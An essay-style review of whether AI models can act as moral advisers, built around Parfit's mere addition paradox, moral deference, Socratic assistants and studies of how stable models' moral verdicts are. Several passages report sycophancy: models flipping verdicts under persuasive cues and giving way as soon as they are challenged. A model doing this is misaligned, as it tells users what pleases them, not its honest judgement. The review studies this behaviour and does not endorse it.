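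Step 2 is also weaker for AI than for evolution. Natural selection doesn't aim at moral truth, but people who write a model's constitution are trying to describe good conduct, and critics can change the writers' minds. If the developers have some moral insight, the model may inherit it. But a verdict that matches their document then isn't independent support for the document, because it repeats the developers' opinion. Companies also want to avoid lawsuits and keep customers, which could lead them to favour a principle whether or not it is true.

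Developers don't create a model's moral views from nothing. The philosopher Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, suggests that models pick up some deep moral understanding from learning to predict human text, and that later training brings out one of many possible characters. If models from companies with very different principles reached the same verdict, no single company's choices would explain it, which would weaken step 1. Lazar asks whether such convergence would be evidence about morality itself, and leaves the question open. But the models learned from much the same human writing, so they could all have picked up the same mistake.

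### Whether careful reflection has a single end point

A model and its user might also disagree permanently without either being wrong. In the January 2026 essay on human-like philosophy, Carlsmith describes much of philosophy as extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. We learn to apply a word such as "wrong" to a limited range of examples, and then have to decide whether it applies to medical experiments on pigs. Carlsmith doubts that there is always one correct way to do this. People can reach different verdicts because they have different values, or because they refine the same values differently. We might still care a great deal that an AI extends our concepts in our way, simply because it is ours, even if we can't say exactly what our way is.

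A reasoner who tends to side with general principles may respond to Parfit's four claims by dropping claim 4, while one who tends to protect firm judgements about cases may drop claim 1. If nothing beyond such habits determines which claim should go, an AI with the first habit could contradict a person with the second without either being mistaken. The AI's verdict would then give the person no reason to change their mind.

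Carlsmith doesn't present this as a case against AI philosophers, and he allows that ethics may have objectively correct answers. He expects advanced AIs to acquire the skill by default, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to use it. He also thinks that an AI with slightly different concepts from ours could behave well in most of the cases that matter. The exceptions tend to be edge cases, where a small difference in the starting concept, or in the method of extending it, can change the verdict. This is a problem for using AI to judge moral theories, because philosophers deliberately choose edge cases.

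Asking people what they would accept on reflection may not help. Carlsmith points out that a very capable AI might foresee how people's answers will change with the way it presents a question. By choosing a presentation, it would influence the result. An AI trying to find out which of the four claims a user would give up would have this problem as soon as it chose which claim to discuss first.

Realists can reply that disagreement between careful reasoners doesn't show that there is no truth. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) summarises the philosopher Timothy Williamson's answer to Street's scenario of communities with different values. He argues that the scenario doesn't show that both communities fail to express mind-independent truths, and that one community's concepts may be more natural than the other's. The *Comments* accept this as far as it goes but locate the underlying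 problem in how to act. Someone could grant that one concept of "better" is more natural, for example, and still wonder whether to act on it.

Another reply is that moral expertise is possible even granting the contingency. Street describes a view on which whether you have a reason to do something depends on whether you would judge so in your own reflective equilibrium. You can be wrong about that now, and somebody else could be right. McGrath makes a related point about the view that a procedure of practical reasoning determines the right answer. If people can carry out the procedure well or badly, some will be better at it than others. But an AI with this kind of expertise could correctly give two users opposite verdicts on claim 4, which would not settle their dispute.

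### Taking a correct verdict on trust

Even if developers overcame all these problems and built a model whose moral verdicts were reliably true, many people would still find something wrong with using it as they use Google Maps. McGrath gives the example of a man who cannot himself see anything wrong with eating meat, but believes it is wrong and has become a vegetarian because his wife told him so. By contrast, nobody would find it strange if he turned left because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, told him to.

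Howell thinks that some kinds of deference are more troubling than others. If you accept a model's answer that eating meat is wrong because the model has more information than you do about animals' capacity to suffer, you are deferring about the facts, which seems harmless. If you ask it to weigh values you already hold, it applies your own principles for you, much as Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor would. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if you don't know which of your values went into the answer. The worst case is adopting a new value only because it is the adviser's. Someone who gave up claim 4 only because a model's answer contradicted it would come close to this.

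According to Hills, such a person lacks the abilities that come with understanding why a moral claim is true. Someone who has that understanding can follow another person's explanation of the claim and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the reasons for the conclusion, both in the original case and in similar ones. People acquire these abilities by practice, and an adviser usually can't pass them on just by stating a verdict.

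For example, suppose a model tells somebody, without giving reasons, that B is better than A+. Now suppose that evening out the difference leaves all 200 people at 6 instead of 8. Moving from A+ to B then lowers the total from 1,400 to 1,200 and the average from 7 to 6, so greater equality is B's only remaining advantage. A person who understood why B was better in the original example would notice that most of the case for it had disappeared, while a person who had simply accepted the verdict might apply it to the new example as well.

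Hills also thinks that understanding affects the moral worth of what people do. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills considers a third, who gives the right change only because someone else said it was right. On her account, the act is right but has no moral worth, because the shopkeeper isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, McGrath also argued in 2009 that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. But in the podcast she said that people can gain knowledge and justified beliefs by deferring about morality, just as they can on other subjects, and that the difficulty is finding the right person to defer to.

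*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a less worrying explanation of the vegetarian's odd behaviour, which is that deferring to an equal looks suspicious on any subject. If two people are looking out of the same window, it would be strange for one to take the other's word about the weather. On this account, deferring to a model should stop seeming strange once the model is clearly a better moral judge than its user, though the user would still need some way to know that it was.

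Hills accepts that deferring is sometimes the best a person can do. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it, and who should therefore believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad. Ignoring a reliable adviser doesn't by itself give anyone more understanding. A person can also start from a verdict and come to hold it for good reasons of their own. They are then no longer deferring by Howell's definition, under which a person defers only while the adviser's word sustains the belief.

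How much the loss matters depends on why the person asked. A doctor who must decide tonight whether to override a patient's wishes mainly needs the right answer. Philosophers who work on the mere addition paradox want to know why one of four plausible claims is false. If they learned from a perfectly reliable model only that it was claim 1, they would know which claim to give up but not what was wrong with it.

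## The case for using AI to examine arguments only

A third view is that AI models should look for gaps in moral arguments, raise objections and point out unstated premises, but leave people to decide what to believe, without giving verdicts of their own.

The main reason for this view is that people can check an objection themselves. Suppose a model warns a user that "not worse than" isn't transitive, and gives Parfit's example of the doctor and the two writers. The user can see whether the example works without knowing how the developer trained the model or how often it has been right before. Even a developer with bad motives could build a model that produces good counterexamples. A user who follows the example also understands the point instead of taking it on trust. If the model only states that B is better than A, the user has nothing comparable to check.

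People can also agree about how good an argument is while disagreeing about its conclusion. Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and Parfit hoped to avoid it, but supporters of either can see that Huemer's version of the argument is harder to resist than the original, because its first step benefits everyone who already exists.

### A Socratic assistant

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed software that would question its users much as Socrates questioned people in Plato's dialogues. Lara calls an expanded version SocrAI in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*. The user states a moral judgement first and has the final say. The assistant asks why the user believes it, whether that is their last reason, and whether a key word has other meanings. It points out factual claims that lack evidence and statements that contradict each other. If an argument is invalid, it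 can write out the steps formally to show where it fails. It would also warn users who had slept badly that this was a poor time to make an important decision.

Lara and Deckers thought that Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor left its users too passive. Someone who receives a recommendation doesn't have to understand how it follows from their principles, and might make no better decisions than before if the software stopped working. Lara and Deckers' Socratic assistant is meant to make people better at moral reasoning, so its success depends on how well they reason without it.

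### Mapping what philosophers have written

A Socratic assistant works on one person's argument at a time. Noichl's *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a 2024 prize essay published by the research group AI Impacts, proposes using models to organise the arguments of a whole field. Philosophy is often pictured as a net in which accepting or denying one premise affects many others. But nobody has drawn the net, because each philosopher writes essays that add to a small part of it.

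Noichl tried this on 1,025 papers about the philosophy of AI. One language model picked out candidate positions, and GPT-4o then recorded a definition of each, the passage where the author took a stance on it, and a score from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). Noichl used the resulting 6,059 distinct positions to draw a map that put papers on similar subjects near each other but separated those that took opposite sides. The map showed opposing groups of papers on utilitarianism and virtue ethics, for example. Noichl judged the result by whether the map made sense, which is a weaker test than comparing the recorded positions with a human expert's reading of the same papers.

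A similar map of population ethics could show which other claims people tend to accept when they reject claim 1, and which combinations nobody has defended. But a popular position may be wrong, so the map couldn't establish which combination is true.

Noichl preferred this modest role partly because the models of the time reasoned badly. They lost track of long arguments, and their simulated debates were full of clichés. Those doubts are now out of date. Noichl's complaint that models couldn't reliably list the European countries that start with Q was outdated within weeks, when the newer o1-preview pointed out that there are none. But the case for mapping also applies to stronger models. Noichl suggests that if models became much better at reasoning, philosophers might need such maps to keep track of what the models produced. Philosophers have since built tools for related work. Daily Nous'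 *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?* (2026) introduced one that two philosophers designed to survey the literature reliably, since general chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist.

### Reasonable answers instead of correct ones

Lazar allows models to give verdicts but doesn't mark them as right or wrong. He counts a response as reasonable if its verdict falls within a socially acceptable range and is supported by good reasoning. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, add that a reasonable agent treats morally similar cases alike and that its mistakes are reasonable too, so that others can predict them and take precautions. One model could give up claim 1 and another claim 4, and both could pass.

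The standard comes from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that citizens of a free society will disagree deeply about morality, but can cooperate without sharing a moral theory as long as they are reasonable. Snoswell and colleagues also give a more technical reason to avoid answer keys based on popular opinion. Combining the judgements of people who are each consistent can produce an inconsistent set. Suppose a third of a group rejects only claim 1, a third rejects only claim 3 and a third rejects only claim 4. Each person's beliefs are consistent, but claims 1, 3 and 4 each have two-thirds support and claim 2 has everyone's. A model that matched the majority on every claim would therefore accept four claims that can't all be true.

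Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that tested models' moral competence. Researchers compared the models' verdicts with reference answers in 52 of the papers, and assessed in only 10 whether the verdicts were reasonable.

Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable. The 29 researchers who said in 2021 that an adequate theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would presumably count that conclusion as acceptable, but many other people might not. A standard based on what a society accepts would also have excluded many early critics of slavery.

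Lazar worries that the range is too generous because it includes unpleasant but permissible views, such as a libertarian's belief that morality asks little more of people than to leave each other alone. Such a view may be tolerable in a neighbour but not in a superintelligent AI. Lazar is even more wary of building such an AI around one demanding theory of moral truth, which would frighten everyone who rejected the theory. Lazar would rather treat the AI like a state, by limiting its power and requiring it to justify its actions in terms that the people affected could not reasonably reject.

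### The four claims without a verdict

Suppose a user tells a Socratic assistant that A+ is worse than A, and so rejects claim 1. When asked why, the user mentions inequality. The assistant could then change the example so that the original hundred people also live at 4. Adding another hundred people at 4 creates no inequality, so a user who objected only to inequality would no longer object. A critical-level theorist with a threshold of 7 would still object, because the score falls from −300 to −600. The user's answer would show which reason they actually hold, but the assistant wouldn't say whether that reason was good enough to reject claim 1.

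On claim 2, the assistant could point out the hidden premise that one person's points are comparable with another's. Without that premise, B can't have a higher total than A+. If the numbers merely rank lives, adding them makes no sense. The assistant could also ask whether people who drop from 10 to 8 lose something that gains elsewhere can't replace, such as the best art or the deepest friendships. The user would decide whether anything is irreplaceable in this way.

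If the user doubted claim 3, the assistant could ask whether transitivity fails everywhere or only when populations differ in size. It could explain the money pump argument and mention that one version of the paradox, which is about choices, doesn't assume transitivity. It would not say whether these problems were serious enough to justify keeping the claim.

On claim 4, it would help to know whether the user objects to B or only to Z. Someone might accept that B is better than A, since everyone in B still lives at 8, but refuse to say the same about Z. The assistant would reply that the argument repeats at every stage on the way to Z, so the user would have to reject some later version of claim 1 or 2, or give up transitivity. It would ask at which stage they would do so, without telling them that Z was worse.

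The user might in the end keep claims 2, 3 and 4 and reject claim 1 for a reason they could explain. The assistant could confirm that this combination is consistent and list what it commits the user to. If the assistant added that claim 1 was the most sensible one to drop, it would be giving a verdict.

### Whether an examiner can stay neutral

Users can check the objections an assistant raises, but not the ones it leaves out. An assistant would make claim 4 look strong if it dwelt on the muzak and potatoes in Z, and claim 1 look strong if it dwelt on the extra people in A+, whose lives are worth living and harm nobody. It could do either without saying anything false. A bias from training may not matter when a user assesses a single objection, but it can affect which objections the user hears.

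No obvious way of ranking objections avoids this. An assistant could start with those that philosophers discuss most, but this would favour whatever journals tend to publish, and Noichl's pilot, for instance, used only papers in English. It could instead start with the objections that conflict most with the user's beliefs. This favours no theory in advance, but a user who starts with bad values might just become more consistently wrong. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, credit this worry to the philosopher Michał Klincewicz and think it is important but easy to overstate, because greater consistency and better information can still correct some moral mistakes.

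Lara and Deckers wanted their assistant to favour no ethical theory, but two of its functions would favour some theories over others. If a user appealed to everyone's happiness in one case and to respect for persons in another, the assistant would ask for a higher principle that reconciled them. Utilitarians have such a principle, but a deontologist who believes in several basic duties may deny that one exists. The assistant would also warn users whose judgements departed far from common sense. It would warn Huemer, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, but not defenders of claim 4.

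Volkman and Gabriels object that Socrates was a philosopher with a point of view, not a neutral questioner. They propose several AIs trained in different traditions, such as a virtual Socrates, a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, which would argue with the user and with each other. They compare this to science, where researchers favour their own hypotheses and rely on rivals to expose their biases. For the mere addition paradox, one AI could defend total utilitarianism, another a critical-level theory and a third the rejection of transitivity. Somebody would still have to choose the AIs, but users could see which views were included, whereas they might never notice what a single, seemingly neutral assistant left out. Volkman and Gabriels accept that hearing so many perspectives could make moral improvement harder, and think that making things harder is a philosopher's proper role.

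Examining arguments can also involve judging premises. Checking validity doesn't require this, but looking for a hidden premise does. An extra premise can make any invalid argument valid, so the assistant has to choose which one to supply. Suppose someone argues that A+ is worse than A because it contains inequality. The assistant could supply the premise that inequality always makes an outcome worse overall, which is easy to attack. It could instead supply the premise that inequality makes A+ worse in one respect and that the value of the extra lives doesn't make up for it. That is harder to attack, but it almost assumes the conclusion. A fair interpreter picks the most plausible premise the speaker could have meant, which requires judging plausibility.

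The assistant can reduce the problem by showing both premises and letting the user choose. If it only graded the argument, the grade would hide its judgements about the premises from the user. Journal referees do both jobs when they list a paper's problems and recommend whether to publish it. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* reports that covert use of AI in refereeing appears to have reached philosophy.

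### What philosophers have made of AI critics

Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, interviewed 21 professional philosophers at American universities. Those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. Some philosophers found models useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic, but none thought models could reliably help with serious critical thinking. The philosophers found the models too neutral because the models described all sides blandly, avoided controversial judgements and gave way as soon as someone challenged them. One philosopher called the models "cowardly". The philosophers also found them too servile because they answered questions without asking any of their own or pursuing a line of thought.

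Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but these interviews remain useful as evidence of what philosophers want from a critic. Ye and colleagues used them to propose three roles. A "Monitor" takes no side and asks awkward questions about choices a philosopher has made without noticing. A "Respondent" adopts a particular set of beliefs and reacts to the user's ideas from that standpoint. An "Interlocutor" has views and interests of its own and may change the subject. Only the Monitor fits the idea of a neutral examiner. The complaints suggest that a critic should be willing to call an objection strong or a reply weak, but they don't show that it must say which claim to give up.

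Later evidence is more favourable to the models' written work. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-year study of 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students. Each year the participants proposed questions they thought would separate people from AI, and rated answers by philosophy professors and a language model without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, GPT-3.5 scored 2.85 in 2023, against 3.45 for the professors. GPT-4 scored almost as high as the professors in 2024, with 3.75 against 3.82, and GPT-4.5 scored higher in 2025, with 4.35 against 3.91.

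In interviews, the same participants expressed more doubt in 2025 that AI could think philosophically. One challenged a model's argument about free will by drawing an absurd conclusion from it, and found that the model just repeated itself or brought in an irrelevant theory. The ratings don't contradict this, because they covered single written answers, not how a model defends an argument against objections. The comparison may also have put the professors at a disadvantage, because each answered one randomly assigned question, perhaps outside their own field.

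By 2026, some philosophers were using AI as a regular discussion partner. Leiter Reports (2026), a philosophy blog, criticised those who have two dozen colleagues to talk to but prefer to work alone with Claude or ChatGPT. Commenters on Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines* disagreed about how precisely authors should acknowledge such help. The philosopher Brian Weatherson saw no need to treat a chatbot's advice differently from a supervisor's. Another commenter replied that authors have to interpret a supervisor's feedback and work it into the paper, whereas a chatbot can write a finished passage of objections and rebuttals for them. An author who pastes in such a passage gets little of the practice that Lara and Deckers wanted their assistant to provide.

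The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein describes supplying the thesis, developing some of the arguments, correcting errors and approving the drafts. Claude's main job was therefore to argue for a conclusion that a person had chosen, not to test it. Lazar notes that current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a problem, so an author who works this way still needs a critic who is free to attack the thesis.

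## Consistency of moral answers across wordings and related questions

Anyone who asks a model for a moral verdict needs to know whether rewording the question would change it. Researchers can test this without knowing which verdict is right. They ask a model several versions of a question and calculate the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes. They can also ask related questions and check whether the answers could all be true together. Most of these tests involve everyday quarrels or emergencies, so some caution is needed in applying their results to problems such as the mere addition paradox.

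### Retelling the same quarrel

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how four models judge personal conflicts when the descriptions are rewritten. The test used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole?, where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask strangers who was in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways, with instructions not to change the underlying conflict. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them preserved the conflict. The four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts.

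| Change to the post | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | Adding that the weather was unusually warm | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue | Adding that most people thought the narrator overreacted | 10.8% |
| Change of point of view | Calling the narrator "the main person" | 24.3% |

Models sometimes change their verdict even when the question stays the same, so the researchers ran each original post three times to get a baseline for these rates. GPT-4.1's verdicts differed across the three runs for 3.9% of posts, and DeepSeek V3's for 13.4%. The average for the four models was 8.3%, so the 7.5% for surface edits looks like noise. But this comparison slightly favors the models, because an original post counted as unstable if any of its three runs disagreed, while each edited post had only one chance to differ from the usual verdict. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after 7.3% of surface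 edits, nearly twice its baseline rate, so irrelevant details probably have a small effect on it.

Changing the point of view flipped verdicts in all four models, from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. Third-person retellings flipped 27.3% of verdicts. First-person versions without the forum's jargon flipped 21.3%, although the change could be as small as replacing the abbreviation "AITA" with "Am I at fault". The jargon may lead a model to imitate the forum's usual verdicts. The instructions also differed between formats, which may have caused some of the flips.

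Not every flip is a mistake. People who tell their own story tend to leave out what counts against them, so a judge might reasonably trust a first-person account less than a neutral one. Some persuasive cues also contain evidence that a fair judge may consider, such as the narrator's admission of having reacted this way before. Other cues only give the narrator's own opinion, so they are closer to a test of sycophancy. Of the flips that occurred, 58.0% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

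Ambiguous cases produced most of the instability. For 200 of the posts, the researchers asked each model for a verdict 15 times. The more a model's answers varied, the more often a rewrite changed the verdict. The paper's abstract gives correlations of 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model, while the main text gives 0.23 to 0.49, so the link seems real but its strength is uncertain. Verdicts that blamed the other party flipped in only 8.9% of cases, compared with 29.8% for those that blamed only the narrator and about half for those that blamed everyone or no one. These rates are hard to reconcile with the reported rate of 12.4% for all rewrites together. Because 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, the weighted average should be about 18% or more. The ordering of the rates is therefore more trustworthy than their exact values.

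Philosophers favour edge cases, so disputes between moral theories probably resemble the forum's ambiguous posts more than its typical ones. If so, a model's verdict on claim 4 of the paradox would be less stable than the overall rate of 12.4% suggests.

### Instructions and answer format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts the same but varied how they asked for a verdict. In their standard set-up, a model gave its verdict first and then explained it. On a sample of 100 original posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the part of the input that developers use for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11% of its verdicts after this move, and GPT-4.1 changed 39%. Giving the models only the post, with no instructions, changed the most verdicts (55.0%).

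The researchers conclude that the set-up affects verdicts more than the way the story is told does. Their figures don't quite establish this, because the sample contained equal numbers of posts from each of the four main verdict categories. This gave it a larger share of ambiguous cases than the full collection, so any change would probably have flipped more verdicts in it. The 55.0% also includes some sorting errors. Models given no instructions write advice instead of picking a category, so another model had to sort their replies. When two people sorted a sample of replies by hand, they chose the same category for only 66.1%, although they agreed in 88.7% of cases on whether the reply held the narrator responsible.

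These problems don't easily explain what happened when the instructions were removed. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies contained no verdict. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. A researcher who makes a model choose between fixed options may therefore learn little about how it responds in ordinary conversation. For example, a model instructed to answer "A" or "B" might give a confident answer about Parfit's populations when it would otherwise have described both sides.

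### Leaning towards "no", and towards "Case 1"

Some wordings push models in a predictable direction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models, including GPT-4o, with people. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first study with a representative sample of 285 Americans and 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the participants in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. When utilitarian reasoning conflicted with deontological rules, the models usually preferred doing nothing to acting, and did so more strongly than the participants. Psychologists call this preference omission bias. A second study, with 490 participants, found it again. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no"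 whichever way the question was worded, while people did not.

In the trolley case, researchers could ask "Should you turn the trolley?" or "Should you leave the trolley on its course?" A model that answers "no" to both has rejected the only two options. Omission bias alone is not contradictory in this way, since many deontologists think that killing is worse than letting die. Researchers can only separate the two biases by asking the question both ways, because both biases favour "no" on the first question, but omission bias favours "yes" on the second. If researchers only ask whether to act, a model that tends to answer "no" will look more deontological than it is. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas.

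In population ethics, the same habit could be mistaken for a serious philosophical position. Suppose a model says "no" when asked separately whether A is better than B, whether B is better than A, and whether the two are equally good. Parfit might have given the same answers, because he thought that many comparisons of value are imprecise. To find out whether the model agrees with him or just tends to say "no", one would have to ask it a question to which his view implies "yes", such as whether the comparison is imprecise.

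Models can also respond to an option's label or position instead of its content. In the Moral Machine task, a model chooses which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto had found that models shared several human preferences on this task, such as saving more lives. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found a flaw in how that study generated its scenarios. When the two groups differed in size, "Case 1" spared the larger one about three quarters of the time, so a model that always picked "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer saving more lives. It would also have seemed to prefer pets to humans, because "Case 1" usually spared the pets.

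Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and varied the format for four open models: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of Llama 2's answers and 20% of Llama 3.1's. Random guessing would change about 50%. Swapping the contents of the two cases changed 78% of Mistral's answers, which is worse than guessing and suggests that its answers often didn't depend on the content. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.6% of the scenarios, and Llama 2 did so for none. The models could follow the task, since they did far better when one option killed people and the other killed nobody, but they became unreliable when they had to weigh one group's lives against another's.

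### Newer models, and changes that ought to matter

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and there is some reason to expect current ones to do better. In the Moral Machine test, the largest model was the most stable, and five models from 2026 gave highly stable verdicts when researchers paraphrased the questions. But paraphrasing is a fairly mild test. It is more like the surface edits, which had little effect even on the older models, than like a change of narrator or answer format.

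Another 2026 study, Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested morally relevant changes. It gave 22 models dilemmas in which the user could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. Altered versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims members of the user's family. Most of the shifts were towards breaking the rule, by 5 to 15 percentage points. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more.

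A smaller shift isn't necessarily an improvement. A robust judge ignores irrelevant details, but many moral theories count it as important whether the hostages are the user's own children. In a survey of 132 people, Sauter and Schirmer found that making the victims relatives or friends moved judgements most, by about 12 points. Most models responded more strongly to a statement of the benefits. Moral theories disagree about whether people or models have the better priorities, and a utilitarian might side with the models.

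Sauter and Schirmer asked each question in three forms, put the options in both orders, and repeated every combination ten times to keep the effects of wording out of their results. The average of these 60 answers is a much better measure of a model's leaning than any single answer. Someone who wanted a model's view of claim 4 could do the same on a small scale by opening several new conversations, reversing the order of the populations in some of them, and asking both whether A is better and whether B is better.

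### Contradictions within one theory

A model can pass all these tests and still give answers that are inconsistent with each other, for instance by endorsing all four of Parfit's claims however they are worded.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions of this sort within a single ethical theory. They wrote four scenarios, including one about lying to a dying mother with dementia and one about dividing a library budget. For each scenario they wrote nine questions, three each in the language of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, without naming the theories. Three small models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) answered all 36 questions. Gemini and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, a formal language with symbols for "necessary", "possible", "obligatory" and "permissible". The researchers then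 compared pairs of answers and counted conflicts.

The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, a figure that comes from the deontological questions in the dementia scenario, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Each theory has 36 pairs in total, because each of the four scenarios has three pairs for each of three models. The paper reports average rates of 25% for deontology, 22% for utilitarianism and 14% for virtue ethics, but its individual results add up to 9, 7 and 3 conflicts, which is 25%, 19% and 8% of the pairs.

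Even the 7 conflicts are doubtful, because the questions about the mother concern different acts. One question is whether lying to her, described as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, is "morally correct". Another is whether telling her the truth, described as rigid adherence to a rule, is morally correct. Answering "yes" to one and "no" to the other is consistent. The first question also stresses the duty to be honest, while the second stresses the duty to protect a vulnerable person, and a deontologist may recognise both duties.

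It is also doubtful whether the worked example shows a contradiction. In Llama's first answer, the right choice depends on motives and consequences. In its second, the choice depends on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm and on long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues point out that these conditions are not equivalent, but both answers could be true, and one person could even give both while explaining the same view. Their library example is more convincing. In one answer, sharing resources evenly is obligatory, while in another, favouring the busiest branches might be justifiable. The study therefore provides some evidence that small models give contradictory answers within a theory, but no usable estimate of how often, and little evidence about the strongest current models.

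### Probabilities that cannot fit together

Contradictions are easier to identify when a model answers in numbers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) describes a test called ACCoRD, which collects probabilities or rankings from separate copies of a model and checks whether these answers obey simple rules. For example, the probability given to a statement X must be at least as high as the probability given to "X and Y", because X is true whenever X and Y are both true.

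Suppose one copy of a model gives a 30% probability that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, and another copy gives a 40% probability that both the Repugnant Conclusion is true and "better than" is transitive. The probability that two claims are both true can't be higher than the probability that one of them is true, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. One can see this without knowing anything about population ethics.

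A similar rule applies to the four claims of the mere addition paradox. Since they cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. With four claims, this means that their probabilities of being true can add up to at most 3:

P(claim 1) + P(claim 2) + P(claim 3) + P(claim 4) ≤ 3

If a model gave the four claims probabilities of 90%, 95%, 95% and 60%, the total would be 340%. The rule allows at most 300%, so the model would have to lower its probabilities by at least 40 percentage points in total. Each answer might still sound sensible on its own, and the one for claim 4 might even sound cautious. A utilitarian would take most of the reduction from claim 4 and a critical-level theorist would take most of it from claim 1, and either change would satisfy the rule.

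ACCoRD has 18 types of rule. Models wrote nearly 14,000 tests, of which the researchers checked and approved 567, and only those count towards the published index. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below perfect consistency. Cooper and colleagues regard inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about those questions by default. The test covers conceptual questions in general, so a model might be more or less consistent in ethics than its score suggests. Separate copies of a model answer the questions, so chance differences between runs may cause some of the violations.

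### The ladder test

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of statements about the world and found that the choices fitted a single ranking. They reported that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger models have more coherent ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar thought a single ranking was too easy to achieve with a fixed list of statements. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), they varied the statements to test whether a model's preferences respond sensibly when one of two options gets better.

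Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each statement, making a ladder of seven steps. After human and automated checks, 100 ladders remained. Models then compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time. A step's win rate against another statement is the share of those 20 comparisons in which the model chose the step. The win rate should never fall as the steps improve.

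As an invented example, take a ladder about the care that a local clinic provides, from terrible at step 1 to excellent at step 7. The statement on the other side is always that the city opens a new park. Three imaginary models might choose the clinic at these rates:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.00 | Fail |
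| Model Y | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Pass |
| Model Z | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Pass |

Model X fails because it chose the clinic 12 times out of 20 at step 4 and 11 times at step 5, a difference of one answer. Model Z prefers the park to even the best clinic, but it passes because the number of times it chose the clinic stays the same at every step. Each real model produced 3,000 such rows, and its score is the percentage with no drop between steps. The score does not measure how large the drops were or whether the improvements affected the model's choices.

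Across 16 set-ups, the average score was 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode scored highest, at 80.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% in reasoning mode and 41.3% without it. Reasoning mode also raised the scores of the two smaller GPT-5.4 models, by 20 and 33 points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Larger models did not reliably do better. The small and much older Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

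Ajayi and colleagues conclude that more capable models aren't automatically more coherent. That may be right, but a model can also score well by being indifferent. They describe the average win rates of Opus 4.6 as notably flat. In reasoning mode, a separate statistical test found a clear trend in only 58.0% of Opus's rows, the lowest share of any set-up. The version of GLM-4.5 that had only learned to predict text showed a clear trend in 87.4% of its rows but had the worst score, 10.1%. So part of Opus's lead may come from rows like Model Z's. Opus also wrote the ladders, which might have given it an advantage.

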